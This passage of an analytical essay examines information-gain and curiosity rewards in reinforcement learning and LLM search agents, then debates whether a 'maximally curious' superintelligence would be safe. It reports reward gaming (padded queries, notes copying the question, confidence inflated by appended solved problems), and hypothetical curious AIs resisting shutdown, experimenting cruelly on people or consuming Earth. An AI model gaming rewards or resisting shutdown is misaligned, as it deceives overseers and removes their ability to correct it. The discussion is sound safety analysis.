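and the designer has to choose β. Making the bonus small compared with the task reward isn't enough, because a bonus can accumulate. Suppose the exit from a maze is worth 1, a television yields a bonus of 0.02 per step forever, and γ = 0.99. Watching the television is then worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, so the agent never leaves. With a bonus of 0.005, watching is worth 0.5. The agent now leaves if the exit is 50 steps away, when it is worth 0.61, but not if it is 100 steps away, when it is worth 0.37. If the bonus of 0.02 instead stopped after ten steps, it would be worth only 0.19 in total, and the agent would watch briefly and then go to the exit.

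Experiments confirm that the weight matters, although it need not be exact. In Burda's large-scale study, the bonus had a weight of 0.01, set without tuning, and scores improved in four of five games with rare rewards. Houthooft and colleagues found a wide range of weights that worked for the car in the valley. The agent explored at the expense of getting out when the weight was above that range, and the bonus had no effect when the weight was below it.

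A bonus that remains after the agent has finished learning the task can lead to strange behaviour. Once the random-network agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull and walked between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay unfamiliar because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them. In a game, the agent can lose at most a life, but a robot with the same reward would have a reason to seek out situations that are rare because they are harmful.

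Some methods deliberately keep the bonus from fading. VIME divides each information gain by the median of recent gains, so an agent that is learning slowly can receive as large a bonus as one that is learning quickly. This makes β easier to choose, but the reward is no longer measured in nats. Even when the bonus fades, the agent may need time to unlearn visiting places that used to be new, which Shyam and colleagues call over-commitment.

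The designer can also give the curiosity and task rewards different time horizons. Burda's random-network agent estimates the future total of each separately. The curiosity total includes rewards from after a game ends, because otherwise the agent would be too cautious to attempt a difficult jump towards a secret room. The task total stops when the game ends, because otherwise the agent could collect some points near the start, die deliberately and repeat this forever. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for the task reward greatly improved the score, but then raising it for the curiosity reward as well made the score worse.

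When the bonus fades and a task reward remains, information is a means to utility, as it was when a bonus led a short-sighted agent to test an unknown lever. Schmidhuber defends curiosity mainly on these grounds. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set by others, and that a built-in drive to learn saves them from having to discover that learning is useful. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

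An agent trained only on a curiosity reward has no other reward to learn from once its surroundings become predictable. After Pathak's agent had learned to play the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* from curiosity alone, it covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. When it continued training there with the same reward, it repeatedly got stuck at one difficult point. Its reward fell almost to zero because it had already learned to predict everything before that point. Its skills gradually deteriorated, and the average distance fell to 98.

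## Rewarding language models for information about the right answer

Developers often train language models on questions they already know the answers to, so they can reward a model for anything that raises the probability it assigns to the right answer. The curiosity bonuses cannot do this. Since late 2025, several groups have used this approach to train *search agents*, language models that look something up, read the results and may search again before answering.

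The usual method for training search agents is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a useless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as a useful one. If every attempt fails, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from the question. In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that all five attempts failed on about 58% of questions at the start of training and on 10% after 200 rounds.

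### A reward for every step

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, reward each step by how much it raises the model's log-probability for the correct answer:

r(*t*) = log π(*a* | *q*, steps up to *t*) − log π(*a* | *q*, steps up to *t* − 1),

where *q* is the question and *a* the correct answer. To get these numbers, they add the correct answer to the agent's work so far, as if the agent were about to give it, and read off the probability of each token. They average the log-probabilities over the tokens, so long answers don't produce larger rewards.

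*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model initially assigns a probability of 0.02 to the right answer, Bolton. The first search shows that the band is Buzzcocks, which raises the probability to 0.10. The second finds a page about the band's origins, which raises it to 0.80. The reward is log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 nats for the first search and log(0.80/0.10) = 2.08 nats for the second. If a third search found a confusing page and the probability fell to 0.40, the reward for that search would be −0.69 nats.

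Wang and colleagues add a reward for the final answer and give each step a discounted share of later rewards, so a search gets some credit for the discoveries it makes possible. Their agents answered more accurately than agents trained with rival methods and learned from fewer examples, especially when the models were small.

In *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that successful attempts during this kind of training accumulated much larger information gains than failed ones. Their method uses the gains mainly to decide which unfinished attempts to continue, and bases the reward on the final answer. Its average accuracy was 2.9% higher than the best rival method's for a model with 3 billion parameters, and 1.8% higher for one with 7 billion.

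### Why a good search can lose reward

Information gain averages over all possible answers and is never negative. The reward for search agents uses only the log-ratio of the correct answer's new probability to its old one, so it is negative if that probability falls.

If the coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent starts out considering both equally likely, one heads raises its probability for the 0.9 bias from 0.5 to 0.9, an information gain of 0.53 bits. The answer-based reward is 0.85 bits if the true bias is 0.9 and −2.32 bits if it is 0.1. After one heads, the true bias is 0.9 with probability 0.9, so the average reward is also 0.53 bits. A perfect reasoner therefore sometimes loses reward when genuine evidence happens to favor the wrong answer, but it never loses reward on average.

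Language models have no such guarantee, because they do not update their beliefs perfectly. Liang and colleagues give three examples. They compare the log-probability of the correct answer after a search with its average when they replace the retrieved documents with ones from unrelated questions:

| Question | With retrieved documents | With random documents | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.13 |
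| The father of the father of modern experimental psychology | −1.82 | −3.54 | 1.72 |
| The completion year of the Eiffel Tower | −0.42 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The second search found information the model lacked. In the third case, the model already had the right year, 1889, and the documents confirmed it. But they also mentioned 1887, when construction began, which led the model to assign a lower probability to 1889. The reward was therefore negative, even though the search query was sensible and the documents were accurate.

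Liang and colleagues therefore ignore any gain or loss smaller than 0.5 nats per token. They also reduce larger losses to a tenth, because full-size losses taught the model to avoid searching. They divide each bonus by the length of the query, because the model otherwise padded its queries to get a larger bonus.

With these safeguards, a model with 3 billion parameters answered 43.0% of questions correctly, averaged over seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% without the information reward. With losses at full strength, accuracy was 39.1%, lower than with no information reward. The reward also gave no improvement when Liang and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with no documents at all, as accuracy was again 40.3%. They attribute this to the difference in length between a full context and an empty one, which affects the model's probabilities whatever the documents contain.

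Hu and colleagues group the model's possible answers by meaning, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one answer. Their reward is the log-probability of the correct group with the retrieved documents minus its log-probability without them. Average accuracy was 29.9% without this reward and 34.6% when it had a weight of 0.6. But accuracy varied irregularly at other weights (32.7% at 0.2, 31.5% at 0.4, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1), so chance may account for part of the improvement.

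### Memories and questions for the user

An agent that reads a very long text in pieces has to decide what to remember. In *InfoMem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) reward such an agent according to how much its final notes raise the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with having no notes. On a test of memory for long conversations, a small model scored 12.8% with this reward and 10.0% with a reward for correct answers alone. On a test of finding scattered facts, the scores were 36.8% and 34.7%.

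Han and colleagues reward notes only when the agent's answer is correct. When they also rewarded notes in failed attempts, accuracy collapsed partway through training. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, reward good searches even in failed attempts. A likely reason the results differ is that Liang and colleagues apply the reward only to the search query, while Han and colleagues apply it to everything the agent wrote, including the wrong answer.

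In another test, Han and colleagues rewarded the agent for notes that made the question, rather than the answer, more probable. The agent learned to copy the question into its notes, and its score on the conversation test fell to 8.0%. The notes contained plenty of information about the question, which the agent already had.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions in simulated customer service, and rewards each exchange by how much it raises the log-probability of the user's true goal. The model earns zero if it asks nothing. The simulated user gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model would be rewarded for vague questions that led the user to reveal the goal. Across five agents, the clarifying questions improved the success rate by 3.7%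 on average and added only 0.3 steps.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, calculate the gain with a frozen copy of the model, because training changes the model's probabilities and could therefore change the reward for the same exchange. *CIGPO* (2026) does the same for agents that read evidence in several stages.

The information reward applies only to questions the agent asks, so Li and colleagues use a separate reward to teach it when to ask. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for asking about a clear one or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. Before this training, their larger model never asked questions. Afterward, it asked questions in response to 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones.

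### Agents that stop asking

In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained only on outcomes often don't learn to seek useful information, which an ideal agent would do without a separate reward.

In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, an agent questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. Training on outcomes alone improved the agent's diagnoses, but its questions did not reveal more new facts. To see how much the agent used the patient's replies, the researchers replaced them all with "Unknown". The untrained agent's score fell from 41.25 to 30.5 and the trained agent's from 61 to 55.5, so the trained agent depended less on the replies. It was also more likely to stick to its first judgement.

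Zou and colleagues call this *information self-locking* and attribute it to the way asking questions and updating beliefs depend on each other. If an agent is bad at updating its beliefs, good questions do not lead to better answers, so training does not reinforce them. An agent that asks bad questions also gets little evidence on which to practise updating. To test the first half of this explanation, they kept an agent's questions the same and had a stronger model, or a set of rules, interpret the replies. The correlation between informative questions and correct answers became much stronger. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent weak in both skills can improve only slowly at either.

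Their remedy is to label individual steps as good or bad and shift credit from the bad steps to the good ones within each attempt. A question is good if the reply contains new information, and an update is good if it raises the agent's confidence in the correct answer. In a task that involved working out a user's preferences, this raised the success rate from 18.3% to 80.3%. Only the label for updates requires a known answer.

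### Whether this is utility under another name

If we add up Wang and colleagues' rewards for one attempt, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

log π(*a* | *q*, all steps) − log π(*a* | *q*).

The agent cannot affect the second term, so the total ranks attempts by the first term, the log score for the correct answer. An agent that maximised the undiscounted total would therefore have an ordinary utility function, under which the best history is the one that leaves it most confident of the right answer.

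In some systems, the subtraction makes no difference. In InfoMem, the log-probability without notes is the same for every attempt at a question, so it normally cancels when training subtracts the average of the successful attempts. The subtracted term should also cancel for Deng and colleagues, who compare questions asked at the same point in a conversation. Yet they report a success rate of 17.8% with the subtraction and 12.8% without it. The formulas do not explain the gap, so it may come from chance or another difference between the runs.

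The log score is still a different utility function from success at the task. Suppose one plan always raises the probability of the right answer to 0.2, and another is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.01. If the agent draws its answer from its own probabilities, the first plan succeeds 20% of the time and the second about 40%. But the expected log score is −1.61 for the first and −2.41 for the second, so the first plan earns more reward for information even though it succeeds less often. *TIPS* avoids this conflict with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. It calculates the probability of the correct answer with a separate teacher model, and its average score was 11.8% higher than with PPO, a standard training method.

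These rewards add credit for individual steps. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this problem, points out that agents may take between 10 and more than 100 turns, and that a single reward at the end penalises an early mistake and dozens of sound later steps equally. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, five attempts all fail to say who directed the film that won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 1994, so a reward for the final answer would score them all the same. But one attempt begins by searching for that year's winner and earns 1.58 nats, while another searches for "best picture movies" and earns 0.08.

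The same example shows how much the reward depends on the recorded answer. That answer is Robert Zemeckis, whose *Forrest Gump* won the award for films of 1994 at a ceremony in March 1995. In the second attempt, the model answered Steven Spielberg, whose *Schindler's List* won at the ceremony in March 1994. Spielberg is a reasonable answer, but training counts it as wrong and rewards searches for evidence about Zemeckis.

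Developers must therefore choose what is worth knowing, and already have an answer, before they can calculate the reward. An exploring robot can earn a reward for whatever it discovers about a building, but a search agent gets nothing for an important discovery unrelated to its question. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an "information gain reward" that doesn't involve the agent's beliefs. For short answers, it depends only on whether the retrieved passages contain the correct answer, so a page that tells the agent nothing new can earn the full reward.

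The division of credit between steps is also partly arbitrary. Hu and colleagues found that the two documents about *Love Bites* and Buzzcocks produced a larger gain together than the sum of their separate gains. The page about the band's origins is of little use until the agent knows which band to look for, so whichever document comes second tends to get more of the credit. The division also depends on the scale. In the example with Bolton, the first search gets 44% of the credit for the two useful searches if we measure changes in log-probability, but only 10% if we measure changes in probability, as Zhang and colleagues do. Neither figure measures how much the search contributed to success. Zhang warns against confusing information gain with causal contribution. A search that finds what the next one would have found anyway has a gain but hardly affects the result.

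### Confidence without an answer

When developers have no correct answers, they can reward a model for its own confidence. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues did this with a method called Intuitor, which gives a high reward when the model's next-token predictions are far from treating all tokens as equally likely. A model that practised mathematics problems this way did about as well on mathematics tests as one trained with the correct answers, and did better at writing code. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Shivam Agarwal and colleagues rewarded low entropy directly. Their model matched or beat models trained on 60,000 problems with answers.

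These rewards resemble information gain, since a Bayesian's entropy falls on average after an observation. But these models receive no new observations, and training only moves probability towards the answers they already give most often. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If training makes it always give the first, its entropy falls by 0.97 bits. It gets the same reward whether the first answer is right, which raises its success rate from 60% to 100%, or the second is, which lowers it from 40% to zero.

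Confidence rewards can therefore help a model whose preferred answers are usually right, but they cannot correct the preferred answers that are wrong. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues found that such rewards improved models early in training, then reduced their accuracy below its starting level. Zhao and colleagues saw a more sudden collapse when they used a frozen copy of the model to measure confidence. The model learned to end its answers with an extra problem that it had already solved, which raised the measured confidence while its accuracy fell.

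Hu and colleagues considered using the fall in entropy as their reward, but chose the probability of the correct answer because a model could otherwise earn a reward for becoming confidently wrong. *InfoPO* rewards an exchange with a user if the reply changes what the agent does next. This requires the agent to respond to something outside itself, but a misleading reply can change its actions as much as a helpful one. When the correct answer is unknown, Liang and colleagues suggest substituting the most common answer among the agent's attempts. If most attempts share a mistake, the agent would then earn its reward by finding documents that support that mistake.

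## Whether an agent that values knowledge would be safe

In July 2023 Elon Musk described the aims of xAI, his new AI company, and said that the safest AI would be a "maximally curious" one. His reasoning, as reported by Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, comes to this:

1. Developers can build an AI that values understanding the universe above everything else.
2. People are among the most interesting things in the universe.
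3. An AI that values understanding will preserve interesting things and let them develop.
4. A superintelligent AI of this kind would therefore let humanity survive and flourish.

Musk supported the second step by arguing that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. He preferred curiosity to morality because anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use.

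Schmidhuber, who invented several curiosity rewards used in machine learning, gives a less comforting version. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he predicts that some AIs will stay fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", while most will leave for space. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he adds that AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it, and that their indifference will then protect people.

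### Making an AI curious

Curiosity has one advantage over morality as a goal, which is that theorists have a formula for expected information gain and nobody has a comparable one for kindness. An agent can at least approximate expected information gain from its own beliefs.

But the formula counts every bit equally, whether or not it concerns people. Human curiosity favours people, so most of us would rather hear what one neighbour said about another than how many electrons a carbon atom has. This preference is part of what people care about, and it is no easier to specify than the rest. Musk's argument therefore uses "curious" in two senses. Information gain is easy to specify, but only human curiosity makes people especially interesting.

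A developer could instead reward an AI for showing curiosity, but as with any training reward, the AI might learn to value something else that earned the reward. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children would complicate matters.

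Alexander doesn't think curiosity is harder to instil than other goals in principle, but he expects mistakes in instilling it to be harder to find. Developers can practise on obedient AIs that do office work, and it is unclear what office work a maximally curious AI would do. Musk also worries that teaching an AI what is good makes it easy for the AI to flip to the opposite. Alexander sees little evidence of this, and says the same flip could make a curious AI prefer dull things, such as moon dust, to interesting ones, such as cities.

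xAI's own chatbot, Grok, has not behaved as Musk hoped. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe one failure in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. They conclude that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. The episode is good evidence that telling a model to seek the truth can fail. It is weaker evidence about curiosity rewards, because an instruction to a finished model is not a training reward.

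In February 2026 Musk told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that future AIs would learn truthfulness from physical tests, since a rocket with an error in its design blows up. Patel replied that an AI can be right about physics and still lie to people. He cited scientists who made real discoveries while working for the Nazi and Soviet governments. Musk answered that people trapped in such a system need not believe in it, but this does not explain why an AI that is good at physics would care about people.

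### Whether people stay interesting

The better a curious agent understands a subject, the less it gains from studying it further. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, healthy rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they found out.

Suppose an AI's goal is to learn how common a trait is among people, and it starts by treating every proportion as equally likely. The first million people it examines give it about 9.4 bits of information about the proportion, and the next eight billion add only about 6.5.

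Musk uses diminishing returns to argue the opposite. When Patel asked why an AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than people, Musk said that eliminating humanity would provide materials for only a few more identical robots, while losing all the information associated with humanity. This is his best reply, because a reward for information gives an agent a reason to preserve a source it has not finished studying. But Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the AI could make its robots different from one another. Diminishing returns also apply to people, so the AI would have a reason to keep a varied sample of them, but not necessarily everyone.

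Mowshowitz also suggests that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Whether an AI would have a reason to bring this about depends on the reward. Suppose a ring is in one of two drawers, and an agent tips the contents of both into a furnace without looking. Its uncertainty about the ring's location falls from one bit to zero, because it now knows the ring is in the furnace, although it never found out which drawer held it. The agent would gain from this if it were rewarded for being certain about the current state of the world, but not if it were rewarded for what it learns from observations, because it knew in advance where the ring would end up.

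Mowshowitz's objection, like Alexander's example of the empty solar system, therefore applies to an AI that values being certain. It does not apply to the KL knowledge-seeker, which would lose a source of information if humanity went extinct while the agent still had something to learn from people.

### Watching people or experimenting on them

An AI that never lost interest in people might still interfere with them. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that their curiosity usually leads them to harm the flies.

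Experiments often provide information that observation cannot. Suppose hungry children do worse at school, and an AI considers two explanations equally likely. Either hunger impairs learning, or something else about poverty causes both the hunger and the poor results. If both explanations predict the same school records, reading the records won't help the AI learn which is right. Taking food away from a randomly chosen group of children could settle the question, and the AI would gain one bit of information.

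Giving extra food to a random group of hungry children could also answer the question. But an AI rewarded only for gaining information has no reason to prefer this kinder experiment, and would choose the cruel one if it were slightly more informative.

Alexander suggests that a curious AI might also let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and prod them, or dissect a few thousand to learn the basic principles and then study simulations that need few resources instead of the survivors.

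The best reply is that experiments can spoil what they study. An agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to postpone irreversible steps, just as the KL agent would read its book before pulling a lever that might trap it. A curious AI might start by watching people and leave some societies undisturbed for comparison. But this would protect people only while the AI could learn more by watching them than by interfering.

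Musk points out that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them instead. Yet the people who protect chimpanzees also care about them for reasons other than curiosity, and people have put many chimpanzees in laboratories out of curiosity. To show that curiosity alone is enough to motivate protection, Musk would need an example in which the protectors had no other reason.

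### Resources and survival

Learning requires instruments, computers and energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. Alexander imagines such an AI taking the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

Schmidhuber answers that the Earth would give an AI little energy, since the planet receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. If what an AI can learn is proportional to the energy it controls, leaving the Earth alone would reduce its potential knowledge by less than a billionth. The AI might well expect to learn more than that from people.

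This reply is reasonable for an AI that already has the rest of the solar system, but an AI built on Earth would have to start with the Earth's resources. The reply also depends on the AI still having something to learn from people. If it doesn't, even a tiny gain from using the Earth would outweigh their value to it. Schmidhuber's "protection through lack of interest" is weakest in that case, because an indifferent AI has no reason to avoid harming people. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he reassures readers that there are still lots of frogs, even though people are smarter. But he admits that people have accidentally exterminated many species.

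Musk himself says that an AI has to exist to understand the universe. Suppose an AI expects to learn 100 bits if it keeps running, and thinks there is a 50% chance that people will switch it off before it learns any of them. It would sacrifice up to 50 bits to prevent that. Alexander therefore recommends building an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, and order it to stop if it began to hurt people. The owner of an AI that valued only curiosity could not rely on such an order to stop it.

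Musk told Patel that people could not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that his predictions about Grok's values were "only probabilities". *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August 2026 he was telling employees that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX's AI division must therefore build it first. Being first would help only if the builder could give the AI the right values before losing control of it. Musk plans to do this by developing "debuggers" that trace an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their origin. Mowshowitz reports that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded by calling safety everyone's job.

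### Curiosity alongside other values

Musk also said that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness. This would strengthen the argument, but only by adding a second value that directly concerns people. Developers would have to specify and instil that value too.

An AI's curiosity can conflict with its concern for people. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks curiosity rewards make an AI less safe, though he expects developers to use them because agents probably need them early in training. He imagines an AI deciding whether to rescue him from a burning house. It cares about his welfare, but it is also curious about what people say and do when they are on fire.

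Byrnes suggests that developers might be able to remove the curiosity reward once an AI is intelligent enough. Even without that reward, an AI that wants to save someone will look for exits and hoses because it needs to know where they are. Similarly, a chess program can learn to protect its queen without a separate reward for doing so. Good's theorem supports this argument for an ideal planner, but removing the reward too early could leave a short-sighted AI that explores too little.

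### Knowledge without an agent

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that agents are likely to develop dangerous subgoals, such as self-preservation and gaining power, whatever their original goal. Instead, they propose Scientist AI, a system that would have knowledge but no desire to obtain it. Its world model generates explanations of the data it is given, and its inference machine estimates the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true.

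In their view, an AI must have intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own to be dangerous in this way. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would act only by reporting probabilities, and its training is supposed to prevent it from developing goals. They argue that a classifier trained with the log score has no goal, because the evidence alone determines its best answer. The classifier would have a preference if a designer gave one class twice as much weight as another.

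Training a system to have accurate beliefs is different from rewarding it for actions that change its beliefs. A system trained on fifty years of hospital records can improve its score only by predicting the records better, since it cannot alter them. An agent rewarded for information gain can also increase its reward by changing what happens to patients, if that produces more informative results.

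Even a reward for accuracy can encourage harmful actions if predictions affect the events they are about. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is 10%, the bank fails 10% of the time. If the forecast is 99%, depositors rush to withdraw, and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected log-score penalty is 0.47 bits for the first and 0.08 for the second. Training the forecaster on the results of its published forecasts would teach it to cause bank runs.

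In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rule this out with *consequence-invariant* training, which uses only a fixed dataset and prior probabilities, so what happens after someone uses a prediction never affects the training. They also want the dataset to record most text as claims that somebody made, not as facts. The system would then treat a company's statement that its product is safe as evidence about both the company and the product, and would have no reason to imitate the company.

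Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The 2026 paper gives a formal safety argument for the Predictor, the part of the system that makes predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of harm too much. To get past this guardrail, a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and his co-authors prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor.

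As a rough illustration, if serious harm required 50 independent errors all to go the wrong way, and each was equally likely to go either way, the probability of harm would be about one in 10¹⁵. However, the errors of a single neural network are not independent, because the same weights produce all of them. The theorem does not require independence, but it does rely on dangerous Predictors being rare among those that training might produce. The paper argues for this assumption and proposes ways to test it, but does not establish it by experiment.

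The paper also describes what the system for labelling claims and facts must do, but it does not provide a finished algorithm. The safety argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that someone builds around the Predictor.

Knowledge-seeking agents would be easy to build. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledged in 2025 that someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then act on its answers. They also suggested using its predictions to design experiments. If a person decides which of the suggested experiments to run, that person's values still govern what happens. If a program automatically runs whichever experiment has the highest expected information gain, the whole system behaves like a knowledge-seeking agent, even though the Predictor inside it has no goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026)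 reports that the organisation is now working on agentic extensions, which will need their own safety argument.

### What the designer no longer has to specify

A designer who rewards information gain doesn't have to list good outcomes, which was part of the idea's appeal to Musk. But such a list would also have given the agent a reason to protect those outcomes. If the reward depends only on information gained, people matter to the agent only as sources of information and as means of getting more.

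A designer could subtract a penalty for harm from the agent's reward, but would then have to decide how much information outweighs each harm. If the penalty for a death is 1,000 bits, the agent will cause a death to learn 1,001 bits. A limit on the probability of harm, like the one in Scientist AI's guardrail, doesn't require weighing harm against information. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, but people may find it easier to agree on that than on a complete account of what is good.
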